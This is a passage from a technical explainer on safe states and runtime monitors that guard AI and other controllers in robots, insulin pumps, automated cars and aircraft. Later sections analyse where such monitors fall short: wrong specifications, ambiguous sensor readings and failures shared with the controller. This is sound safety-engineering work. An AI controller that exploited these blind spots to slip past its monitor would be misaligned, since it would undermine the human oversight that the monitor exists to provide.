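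A robot may also fail to reach a standstill. In mid-step, it has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can tip it over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an emergency stop as a manoeuvre that succeeds only from some states. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests of a learned stopping controller from 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The controller succeeded in 96.4 percent of them, but stops became much less reliable once the robot was moving faster than 2 to 3 m/s.

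When a stop looks infeasible, the system built by Long and colleagues no longer tries to keep the robot upright and sets the joints to resist motion gently, so that the robot goes down with some control. They argue that this can be better than forcing a stop that ends in a fall anyway. A robot lying on the floor is stable and needs no power, but it may hit someone on the way down. A designer could have the robot stand still until people have moved away, then sit down and switch off.

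No published standard settles which of these states is acceptable. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, and it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. The news site ZDNet Korea reported in *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) that the committee was aiming to publish it around May 2028. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers robots outside industry, and a revision of it is at the final-draft stage.

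### An insulin pump without its controller

Although an insulin pump can stop instantly, "off" is not a safe state because the patient still needs insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that accept commands from separate dosing software. It requires measures that keep therapy safe when communication is interrupted, lost or restored, such as "reverting to a preprogrammed, safe drug delivery rate".

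Suppose a patient needs 1 unit of insulin an hour to keep their blood glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 40 mg/dL. Their glucose is 190 mg/dL, somewhat high, so the dosing software raises the rate to 3 units an hour. It is due to lower the rate again after half an hour, but the link fails just after the pump receives the first command. The table compares three responses over the next four hours, ignoring meals and the delay before insulin acts.

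| Pump's response | Insulin delivered | Compared with need | Where glucose is heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0 units | 4 too few | 350 mg/dL |
| Continue the last command | 12 units | 8 too many | Far below a survivable level |
| Revert to 1 unit an hour | 4 units | Equal | 190 mg/dL |

Continuing the last command is the most dangerous option. After 90 minutes the pump has delivered 3 surplus units, enough to lower the patient's glucose to 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, and it is still delivering insulin at a high rate. Switching the pump off does harm more slowly. Half an hour without insulin raises glucose by only 20 mg/dL, but people who use pumps usually take no long-acting insulin, so several hours without delivery can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If the last command had been to pause delivery because glucose was falling,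 continuing it would have had the same effect as switching the pump off.

The preprogrammed rate leaves glucose above the software's target, but it gives the patient time to notice an alarm and take over. It is not safe indefinitely. If exercise halves the patient's insulin need to 0.5 units an hour, the fixed rate lowers their glucose by 20 mg/dL an hour, and a patient who starts at 110 reaches 70 in two hours. Designers can build the reversion into the pump by giving every command an expiry time. If the raised rate lapses after 30 minutes unless the software renews it, a patient whose pump loses the link receives no more than the 1 extra unit the software had commanded.

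The patient may also receive a double dose when the link returns. Suppose the software orders 5 units for a meal and the pump delivers them, but the link fails before the pump can confirm. If the software repeats the order when the link returns, the patient may receive 10 units. The FDA requires manufacturers to show by testing that the pump handles a lost link properly both during and after the outage. The pump must also keep a record of deliveries, commands and confirmations. If each order has its own number, the software can avoid the error by reading this record before it sends another order.

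The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. It uses the term *fallback mode* for the state a device enters when automatic control stops or becomes unreliable. The right mode depends on the treatment. Stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure can be dangerous within minutes, but with a sedative, continuing may be more dangerous because too much can stop the patient's breathing.

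### Where a car may stop

For automated vehicles, the usual term is *minimal risk condition*. The entry *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) in CCAM Taxonomy, a European glossary, defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The definition requires the risk to fall, but not to any particular level. Stolte and colleagues point out that a car can therefore reach a minimal risk condition without reaching a safe state.

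The term also doesn't specify what to compare the car with. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can reach within the limits of its driving software from the condition people should expect it to reach given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the software cannot find the hard shoulder, stopping in a motorway lane may be the best the car can do, even though the road allowed a safer stop.

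The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, uses the more modest term *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a revised explanation proposed during drafting. According to this explanation, the requirements set out when a car must seek the condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the possible places include its lane, the shoulder, off the highway and the nearest parking spot. Some of these places are much more dangerous than others, so reaching a mitigated risk condition is weak evidence of safety by itself.

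Stopping can itself cause a crash. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examined a remotely driven car that brakes in a straight line when it loses its connection, and found a real risk that the car behind would hit it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 27 metres if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², but only about 7 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². However, the gentler stop means the front car travels 37.5 metres without a remote driver, instead of 14. The car can only choose well between the two if it can still detect what is ahead and behind.

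In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider a car that meets a construction site its software cannot handle. A remote driver starts steering it through, but the radio link fails halfway. The software is outside the conditions it was designed for, and the remote driver has no control, so neither can bring the car to a suitable stop. They propose that a car should accept remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can carry out the stop by itself. Engineers then have to prove the reliability of equipment they can test, rather than that of the radio link, which is almost impossible to guarantee.

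Once the car has stopped, someone must decide whether it should stay there. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that regulations and standards give almost no detail about this stage. Under the EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone, but staying stopped until then may be too dangerous.

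Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a repair truck takes an hour to arrive, and moving a damaged car to the shoulder carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of a serious crash. If the risk in a motorway lane is 1 in 1,000 per minute, waiting there for an hour carries a risk of about 6 percent. If the shoulder is a hundred times safer, moving there and waiting carries a total risk of about 0.11 percent, so the car should move. On a quiet street where the risk in the lane is only 1 in 200,000 per minute, waiting for an hour carries a 0.03 percent risk, which is less than the 0.05 percent risk of moving, so the car should stay. Kröger and Brettin add that an operator may find both options unacceptable, and they suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive on roads where an emergency stop would leave it with only those options.

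### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It should have stayed where it was, but it tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at roughly 11 km/h. Cruise said in its recall report to the US road-safety regulator that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and had therefore commanded the car to pull out of traffic.

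Pulling over is normally sensible because a car at the kerb is less of a hazard than one in a lane. Here it failed both the independence test and the bystander test, because it relied on the same misinterpretation of the collision that made pulling over dangerous. The car was already in a safer state when it first stopped, and it moved again without evidence that the space beneath it was clear.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash. Cars that stay put after a collision will sometimes block a lane because of a harmless bump. That is usually a minor problem with one car, but a bigger one when a whole fleet stops at once, as robotaxis have done in San Francisco and Wuhan.

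A regulator that records only whether cars reach their final condition will learn little about dangerous manoeuvres on the way. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, commented that the draft UN reporting rules did not require manufacturers to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users during the manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, 2026).

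### Handing over to a person

Many designs rely on a human as the fallback. A person may well handle the situation better than any simple controller, but only if they are available, alert and quick enough.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car (*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, 2019). An average doesn't show the slow responses, which matter most for safety. In a simulator experiment without time pressure, Eriksson and Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). A car at 30 m/s travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 770 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers might have responded faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still not understand what is happening on the road.

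Asking the driver to take over is therefore one way to seek a safe state, but the car needs another way if nobody responds. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. Under the 2026 regulation, a system with features that rely on a driver as the fallback must check that the driver is ready and seek a mitigated risk condition if the driver doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

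Remote operators face different difficulties. Kröger and Brettin describe an operator who may have been idle for hours, may be responsible for several vehicles, and must suddenly work out why one has stopped. Most of the information comes from the stranded car's own sensors, and a fault in those sensors may be why it stopped. If the car stopped because it lost its connection, the operator cannot help until the connection returns, and someone may have to travel to the car.

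When an insulin pump's alarm sounds at night, the patient is supposed to take over, but they may sleep through it, and low blood sugar can leave them too confused to respond correctly. The pump's preprogrammed rate therefore has to be safe for as long as the patient might plausibly take to respond, which could be until morning.

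## How a fallback controller keeps the safe state within reach

A fallback controller can reach a safe state only if it takes over early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor that reacts only when the car crosses a limit would be too late.

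The monitor therefore needs an earlier boundary. The *recoverable set* contains the situations from which the fallback controller can still reach a safe state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it formally as a set of states that all satisfy the limits and from which the fallback always keeps the system inside the set. A car's fallback must be able to brake to a stop before the obstacle and stay there. An aeroplane's fallback might fly in circles, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

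The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. The same car has a smaller recoverable set with a fallback that brakes gently than with one that brakes hard. Hobbs and colleagues also describe the *viability kernel*, the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve with the same actuators. No fallback can keep the system safe once it has left the viability kernel.

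### The switching rule

In each control cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's action would produce by the next check. If that state is in the recoverable set, meaning the fallback could still reach a safe state from it, the action goes to the actuators. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

This rule works by induction. If the system starts inside the recoverable set, an accepted action keeps it there because the monitor has checked that it will, and the fallback's action keeps it there by definition. The system is therefore recoverable at the next check and every later one, however bad the primary controller's proposals are. The argument assumes that the monitor correctly measures the current state and predicts the next one, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that assumption.

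*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to apply the rule. The monitor can simulate one step ahead, or it can compute every state the system might reach in one step. It can also skip the prediction and use a smaller set, with a margin equal to the farthest the state could move in one step. The fallback takes over as soon as the system leaves this smaller set.

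Take a car whose fallback brakes in a straight line. It travels at speed v, the brakes act after a delay τ, and they slow the car at a rate b. The fallback has to take over when the free distance ahead falls to

vτ + v²/(2b).

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 metres. The table shows what happens if the monitor switches at exactly 35.6 metres and one of its assumptions is wrong.

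| What is really the case | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions are correct | 35.6 m | No impact |
| The brakes achieve 3.6 m/s² | 38.8 m | 4.7 m/s |
| The brakes achieve 3 m/s² | 45.0 m | 7.5 m/s |
| The obstacle is 2 m closer than measured | 35.6 m, with 33.6 m available | 4.0 m/s |
| The car is travelling at 16 m/s | 40.0 m | 5.9 m/s |
| The primary controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 39.8 m | 5.7 m/s |

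Even small errors matter, because the impact speed grows with the square root of the missing distance. A shortfall of 2 metres leads to an impact at 4 m/s, and a shortfall of half a metre still leads to one at 2 m/s. The last row is easy to overlook. The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the primary controller is still in charge then and may be doing the wrong thing.

A cautious designer would allow for several errors at once. With braking of 3 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² during the delay and a distance error of 2 metres, the switching distance rises to 52.4 metres. The fallback then takes over about 1.1 seconds earlier than the ideal formula requires, which is unnecessary on most days.

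Not every fallback brakes. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, consider a drone that meets another head-on and moves sideways to let it pass. The two must stay a distance D apart, each flies at up to V, and the drone can accelerate sideways at A. Moving aside by D takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the gap closes at up to 2V. If the monitor checks every τ seconds, the fallback must take over when the gap falls to

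D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

For D = 50 metres, V = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, this distance is 270 metres. The NASA team proved rules for such systems with PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. In another example, a drone follows a leader, and trying to prove the system safe revealed an upper limit on the time between checks.

The same rule can limit insulin doses. In the earlier pump example, 3 surplus units were enough to take the patient's glucose from 190 mg/dL to the lower limit of 70, so the pump can accept no more than that, including insulin that has not yet acted. If the sensor may read 15 percent too high, the true value could be as low as 165, and the limit falls to 2.4 units. The pump cannot take insulin back, so it has to apply the limit before delivering the dose.

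### Computing the recoverable set in advance

In the original form of Simplex, engineers work out the recoverable set before the system runs, using a model of the machine and a fallback they have already verified. If the machine's equations and limits are linear, they can obtain both the fallback and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no such direct method for nonlinear machines.

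A common way to find a recoverable set is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that never rises while the fallback is in control. If every state below a certain level of this quantity satisfies the limits, those states form a recoverable set, because the fallback can never push the system above that level. This set is often much smaller than the full set of states the fallback can recover from, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

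Engineers can find the largest possible set by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, usually on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, and an aircraft described by eight variables needs 10¹⁶. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this growth makes the method impractical for systems with many variables.

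Once the set exists, checking a state against it is quick, and the check need not be very cautious. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested precomputed switching conditions on a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) run by a neural controller. The fallback took over only a short time before a violation became unavoidable, and the system stayed safe even when an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs.

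### Checking the fallback while the system runs

The alternative is to simulate the fallback in every cycle. Engineers then need to identify only a small set of states known to be safe, such as those in which the car is stationary. If the simulated fallback reaches this set without breaking a limit, the current state is recoverable. The monitor doesn't need a map of the whole recoverable set, but it needs a fast computer and an accurate model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

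Black-Box Simplex takes this further and drops the requirement for a verified fallback. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback makes a plan that starts with that command and is meant to end safely.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the system would stay within its limits throughout and indefinitely afterwards, the new plan replaces the one in memory.
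4. If the plan fails the check, or if a controller or the check itself takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
5. The monitor sends the next command of the stored plan to the actuators.

The system starts with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it. Mehmood and colleagues use this to prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. A monitor that rejected every proposal would also keep the system safe, but the primary controller would never be used. They therefore also prove that the primary controller's command is used every time if each of its commands leaves a way to safety, the fallback always finds such a way, and the monitor always accepts it.

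In one of two simulations used to test the design, robots on the edge of a circle crossed to the opposite side. The researchers cut short the controllers' calculations to provoke mistakes. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7.

The other simulation used F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft, and the monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex interfered much less, with a closest approach of 1,600 feet. With 15, the networks alone caused a collision,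 while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

A margin of half a foot is plausible only in a simulation where the monitor's model matches the aircraft. The method also needs considerable computing power. On a laptop, the software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, one processor simulating all 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each. With a separate processor for each aircraft, the software would cover about 110 seconds.

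### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it, which can make the intervention abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gradual correction instead. It assigns each state x a number h(x), which is zero on the boundary of the recoverable set and positive inside. The filter allows h to fall, but only slowly when h is small:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, h may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave. Among all the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command:

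u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and the actuators' limits.

For the braking car, let d be the free distance and u the commanded acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Ignoring the delay, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left over if the car braked to a stop now. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. With α(h) = γh, the inequality becomes

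u ≤ −b + bγh/v.

Suppose v = 15 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second, and the primary controller wants to accelerate at 1 m/s². With 90 metres free, the filter allows up to 4.25 m/s², so the command passes unchanged. At 60 metres, the filter cuts the acceleration to 0.25 m/s². If the car is still travelling at 15 m/s at 43.1 metres, the filter makes it brake at 2 m/s². At the same speed with 28.1 metres free, the filter makes it brake at the full 4 m/s².

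The gradual response makes this filter more cautious, so it starts to restrict the car at about 66 metres, whereas a Simplex monitor with no delay would not need to intervene until 28.1 metres. Raising γ to 2 postpones the first correction to 37.5 metres but makes it more sudden.

The guarantee holds only if the actuators can always carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. A poor choice of h can break the guarantee. If a designer used the distance alone, h = d, then dh/dt would be −v whatever the controller did, and the filter could not change it by correcting the command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for cases where the filter finds no acceptable command.

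With several actuators, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle, but some systems can avoid this. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) describes an aircraft filter that needs only two clamping operations and some fixed matrix arithmetic. This filter kept three quantities within their limits in a detailed simulation, although the proof covers only a simplified linear model.

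A hand-made barrier function can also fail to look far enough ahead. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a filter built on one, using simulated delivery drones that had learned to avoid each other by changing speed. They falsified the drones' satellite positions by up to 60 metres. The filter worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false data, then overrode any action that failed a barrier condition one second ahead. Over 100 episodes per setting, it barely changed the number of near-collisions.

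Zongo and Wei then gave the same worst-case traffic picture to the learned controller and left its actions unchanged. Near-collisions fell by 90 percent, from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. They conclude that the one-second condition had disrupted the multi-step avoidance manoeuvres the controller had learned. Their filter also predicted each drone's next position by assuming that the other drone would hold its speed, which is a weak assumption in dense traffic. However, when satellite navigation worked perfectly, the worst-case picture raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. It also doesn't guarantee safety, which still depends on how the learned controller responds.

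### Reachable sets

A single simulation shows what happens if the model is exactly right. A reachability-based filter instead computes a *reachable set*, which contains every state that could result from the known range of errors and disturbances. It accepts an action only if the fallback would be safe starting from every state in that set.

Suppose the car's brakes may slow it at anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², and its position is known to within 1 metre. From 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, it stops somewhere between 29 and 46 metres ahead. The filter therefore requires 46 metres, even though the car would usually stop sooner.

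Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so filters use simpler shapes that enclose them. This is safe but makes the filters more cautious, because the shapes include states that can never occur. The computation can be fast. Mehmood and colleagues computed the sets for a whole plan in about 1.5 milliseconds for seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds. These methods cannot yet handle large nonlinear systems such as the group of 15 aircraft.

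*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan) combines reachable sets with a stored plan. Engineers identify a region where a verified fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The primary controller may leave that region if it supplies a sequence of future commands that leads back and the reachable sets show that the sequence works under every allowed disturbance. A larger region takes more work before deployment, but it makes a way back easier to find and so reduces computation while the system runs.

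| Method | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees | Computation in operation | Where caution comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a precomputed set | A model, a verified fallback and its recoverable set | Safety for any primary controller | Very little | A computed set smaller than the true one |
| Black-Box Simplex | A model, a correct checker and a safe first plan | Safety even if both controllers are faulty | A simulation in each cycle | A fallback that fails to find safe plans |
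| Control barrier function | A model and a valid function h | Safety with the smallest correction | Usually a small optimisation in each cycle | Restrictions that begin before the boundary |
| Reachability filter | A model, error bounds and a fallback or return plan | Safety for every error within the bounds | Moderate to very heavy | Allowing for the worst case everywhere |

All four guarantees are conditional on the model. If the road is icier than anything the engineers allowed for, none of them applies.

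### Returning control to the primary controller

In traditional Simplex, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. This is simple, but a delivery robot that stops for one bad command never finishes its delivery. If control returns to the primary controller too early, however, the system may switch rapidly between the two. A car might brake until it is just inside the recoverable set, accelerate out of it under the primary controller, and brake again a moment later. This chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

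Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, uses a stricter condition for returning control to the primary controller than for taking it away. For an artificial pancreas, the monitor simulates the primary controller for a number of steps and returns control only if the fallback would not have to take over again during that time. For a wheeled rover, the monitor simply waits until the rover is a set distance inside the boundary. A car could similarly switch to the fallback at 35.6 metres and switch back only when at least 50 metres are free.

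The choice of return condition affects how smoothly the system runs and how much work it gets done. It does not affect safety, provided that control never returns in a state where the switching rule would take it away. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be stable as well as safe before control returns, which would rule out returning control of a swerving car to the software that caused the swerve.

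Another option is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the danger passing or a person resetting the system. A human reset makes sense when the primary controller's mistake suggests a lasting fault, since returning control, however well timed, would then only lead to another intervention.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 applies the switching rule with a single fallback manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain on a digital map, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

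By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s needs about 440 metres of height to level its wings and pull out at 5 g. If levelling the wings takes one second, the aircraft loses about 141 metres in that time. The 5 g pull leaves roughly 4 g to bend the flight path, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses about another 300 metres.

Starting much earlier would annoy pilots who were about to pull up anyway. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the example above, the recovery would then begin at most about 210 metres higher than necessary. The designers' requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions,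 and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual filter in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. In each cycle, the filter simulates this turn and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

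u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Here β is a positive constant. λ rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 on the boundary, where the fallback has full control. At 200 m/s and a bank angle of 60 degrees, an aircraft's turn radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a virtual fence must start turning at least that far away.

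Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits each time. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded value and the real actuators responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter began to intervene rather far above the minimum altitude.

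These results are more convincing than simulated ones because the aircraft was real and the pilot was trying to defeat the filter. The model treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind. However, 14 test points are too few to estimate a failure rate. A human pilot also supplied the commands in every test, and an AI controller could reach the limits in ways no test pilot tried.

### Evidence from simulated driving

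A monitor can also detect a problem that the fallback is too weak to solve. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They gave it faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Their monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would lead to a collision or make the mission impossible.

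In 108 runs per method, the mission succeeded about 44 percent of the time without a monitor and 73 percent with the proposed monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety also had a 44 percent success rate, because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near another vehicle. Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52 percent and looking four steps ahead gave 72 percent, but extending this to eight steps added almost nothing.

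In all 30 runs that failed with the new monitor, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the mission, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of driving safety. One likely reason is that the monitor simulated the primary controller's command but not the fallback's response. It checked whether the command would lead to trouble within a few steps, but the switching rule requires checking whether the fallback could still get the car out of dense traffic afterwards.

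### When the monitor itself is gone

If the monitor fails, the fallback has to start without a command from it. The switching rule can cover this case if the delay τ includes the time needed to notice the failure. In the earlier heartbeat example, noticing the failure and applying the brakes took half a second, the same delay as in the braking example. The car can therefore still stop in time if at least 35.6 metres are free when the monitor sends its last heartbeat and the car does not speed up before braking. Waiting for five missed heartbeats instead of three would raise the required distance to 38.6 metres.

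The brake controller also needs a plan to follow once its heartbeat timer expires. Black-Box Simplex always keeps a checked plan in the monitor's memory and switches to it if either controller crashes or a check takes too long. But its safety theorem assumes that the monitor keeps working, and if the monitor loses power, the plan is lost. Designers can avoid losing the plan by sending each approved one to the brake controller, which carries it out if no newer one arrives in time.

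Stored plans go out of date. A plan to brake at 4 m/s² for 3.75 seconds can't adjust for a cyclist who pulls out a second later, but it is short enough that errors have little time to build up. A drone might need two minutes to reach a landing site, and in that time a speed error of just 0.1 m/s would put it 12 metres off course. A long plan therefore needs a fallback controller with its own working sensors to correct such errors on the way.

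The F-16 system takes the opposite approach and disables itself when a supporting part fails. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling it is reasonable because a trained pilot is normally flying and is no worse off than without the system. The case for switching the protection off is much weaker when the controller is an AI that nobody can fully verify.

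Losing the monitor may also leave the system with a weaker fallback. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s can avoid an obstacle by steering 2 metres to the side at 4 m/s². This takes one second, so with the half-second delay the car needs about 22.5 metres, compared with 35.6 metres to stop. But if the car relies on the monitor's sensors to find a clear path, it can only brake once the monitor is lost. That could happen at any time, so the monitor has to keep 35.6 metres free even while it is working.

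## Whether the monitor can carry the safety case alone

Several of the guarantees for monitors hold for any primary controller at all. That suggests an attractive safety case, in which engineers verify the monitor once and make no claims about the AI. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this promise *separation*. It appeals to developers because they update learned components far more often than anyone could repeat a full safety argument. The argument runs as follows:

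1. The monitor is simple enough to verify.
2. The monitor can observe everything it needs to judge an action.
3. The monitor does not tend to fail in the same situations as the primary controller.
4. Every action has to pass the monitor.
5. Therefore the system is safe whatever the primary controller does, and developers may replace the AI without a new safety case.

Engineers who use the argument often add a figure for the monitor's *coverage*, the share of the primary controller's dangerous errors that the monitor catches in time. They then treat coverage as a fixed property of the monitor, which it usually isn't.

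### A verified monitor can check the wrong thing

Verification shows that a monitor meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its specification. The failures came from requirements that overlooked or mishandled a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

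A monitor's specification can also be wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data bus, because the designers thought such rates implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset of the bus, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor did what its specification required, so proving that it met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

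If a monitor would need AI to perceive its surroundings, designers can sometimes have it check something simpler. A nuclear protection system, for example, checks a few flows, temperatures and pressures against limits instead of modelling the reactor core in detail. This approach works for an insulin pump, where the dose is a number, but not for detecting whether a person is lying under a car. When no simpler check will do, Bloomfield and Rushby have called for research on AI-based checkers that differ in design from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. That may be the best available option, but the safety case then rests on measured reliability instead of proof.

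### What the monitor cannot observe

Even a flawless monitor cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same sensor readings. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve when the readings are ambiguous.

Take a car that has just been in a collision, like the Cruise car in San Francisco. In the harmless situation, something has bumped its side and it should pull over. In the dangerous one, a pedestrian is underneath and pulling over would drag her. Let α be the probability that the monitor permits a dangerous action in the dangerous situation, and β the probability that it refuses to let the car pull over in the harmless one. Let δ measure how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

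α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor permits pulling over with probability 1 − β in the harmless situation and with probability at most α in the dangerous one. Since it decides from the readings, these two probabilities can differ by at most δ, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If δ is 0.2 and the designers tolerate a 1 percent risk of permitting the dangerous manoeuvre, the monitor must refuse at least 79 percent of the harmless ones. Better software cannot lower that figure, but a sensor under the car could, because it would raise δ. Without one, the designers can still keep the car safe by permitting only actions that are acceptable in both situations, such as staying put on a quiet street. They can also have the car hand over to the fallback, or show at the design stage that the dangerous situation cannot arise.

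### Two calculations of the accident rate

Suppose a primary controller makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and its monitor fails on one such demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the accident rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Now suppose they share a camera, and in 5 percent of cases the glare that caused the controller's error also blinds the monitor. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

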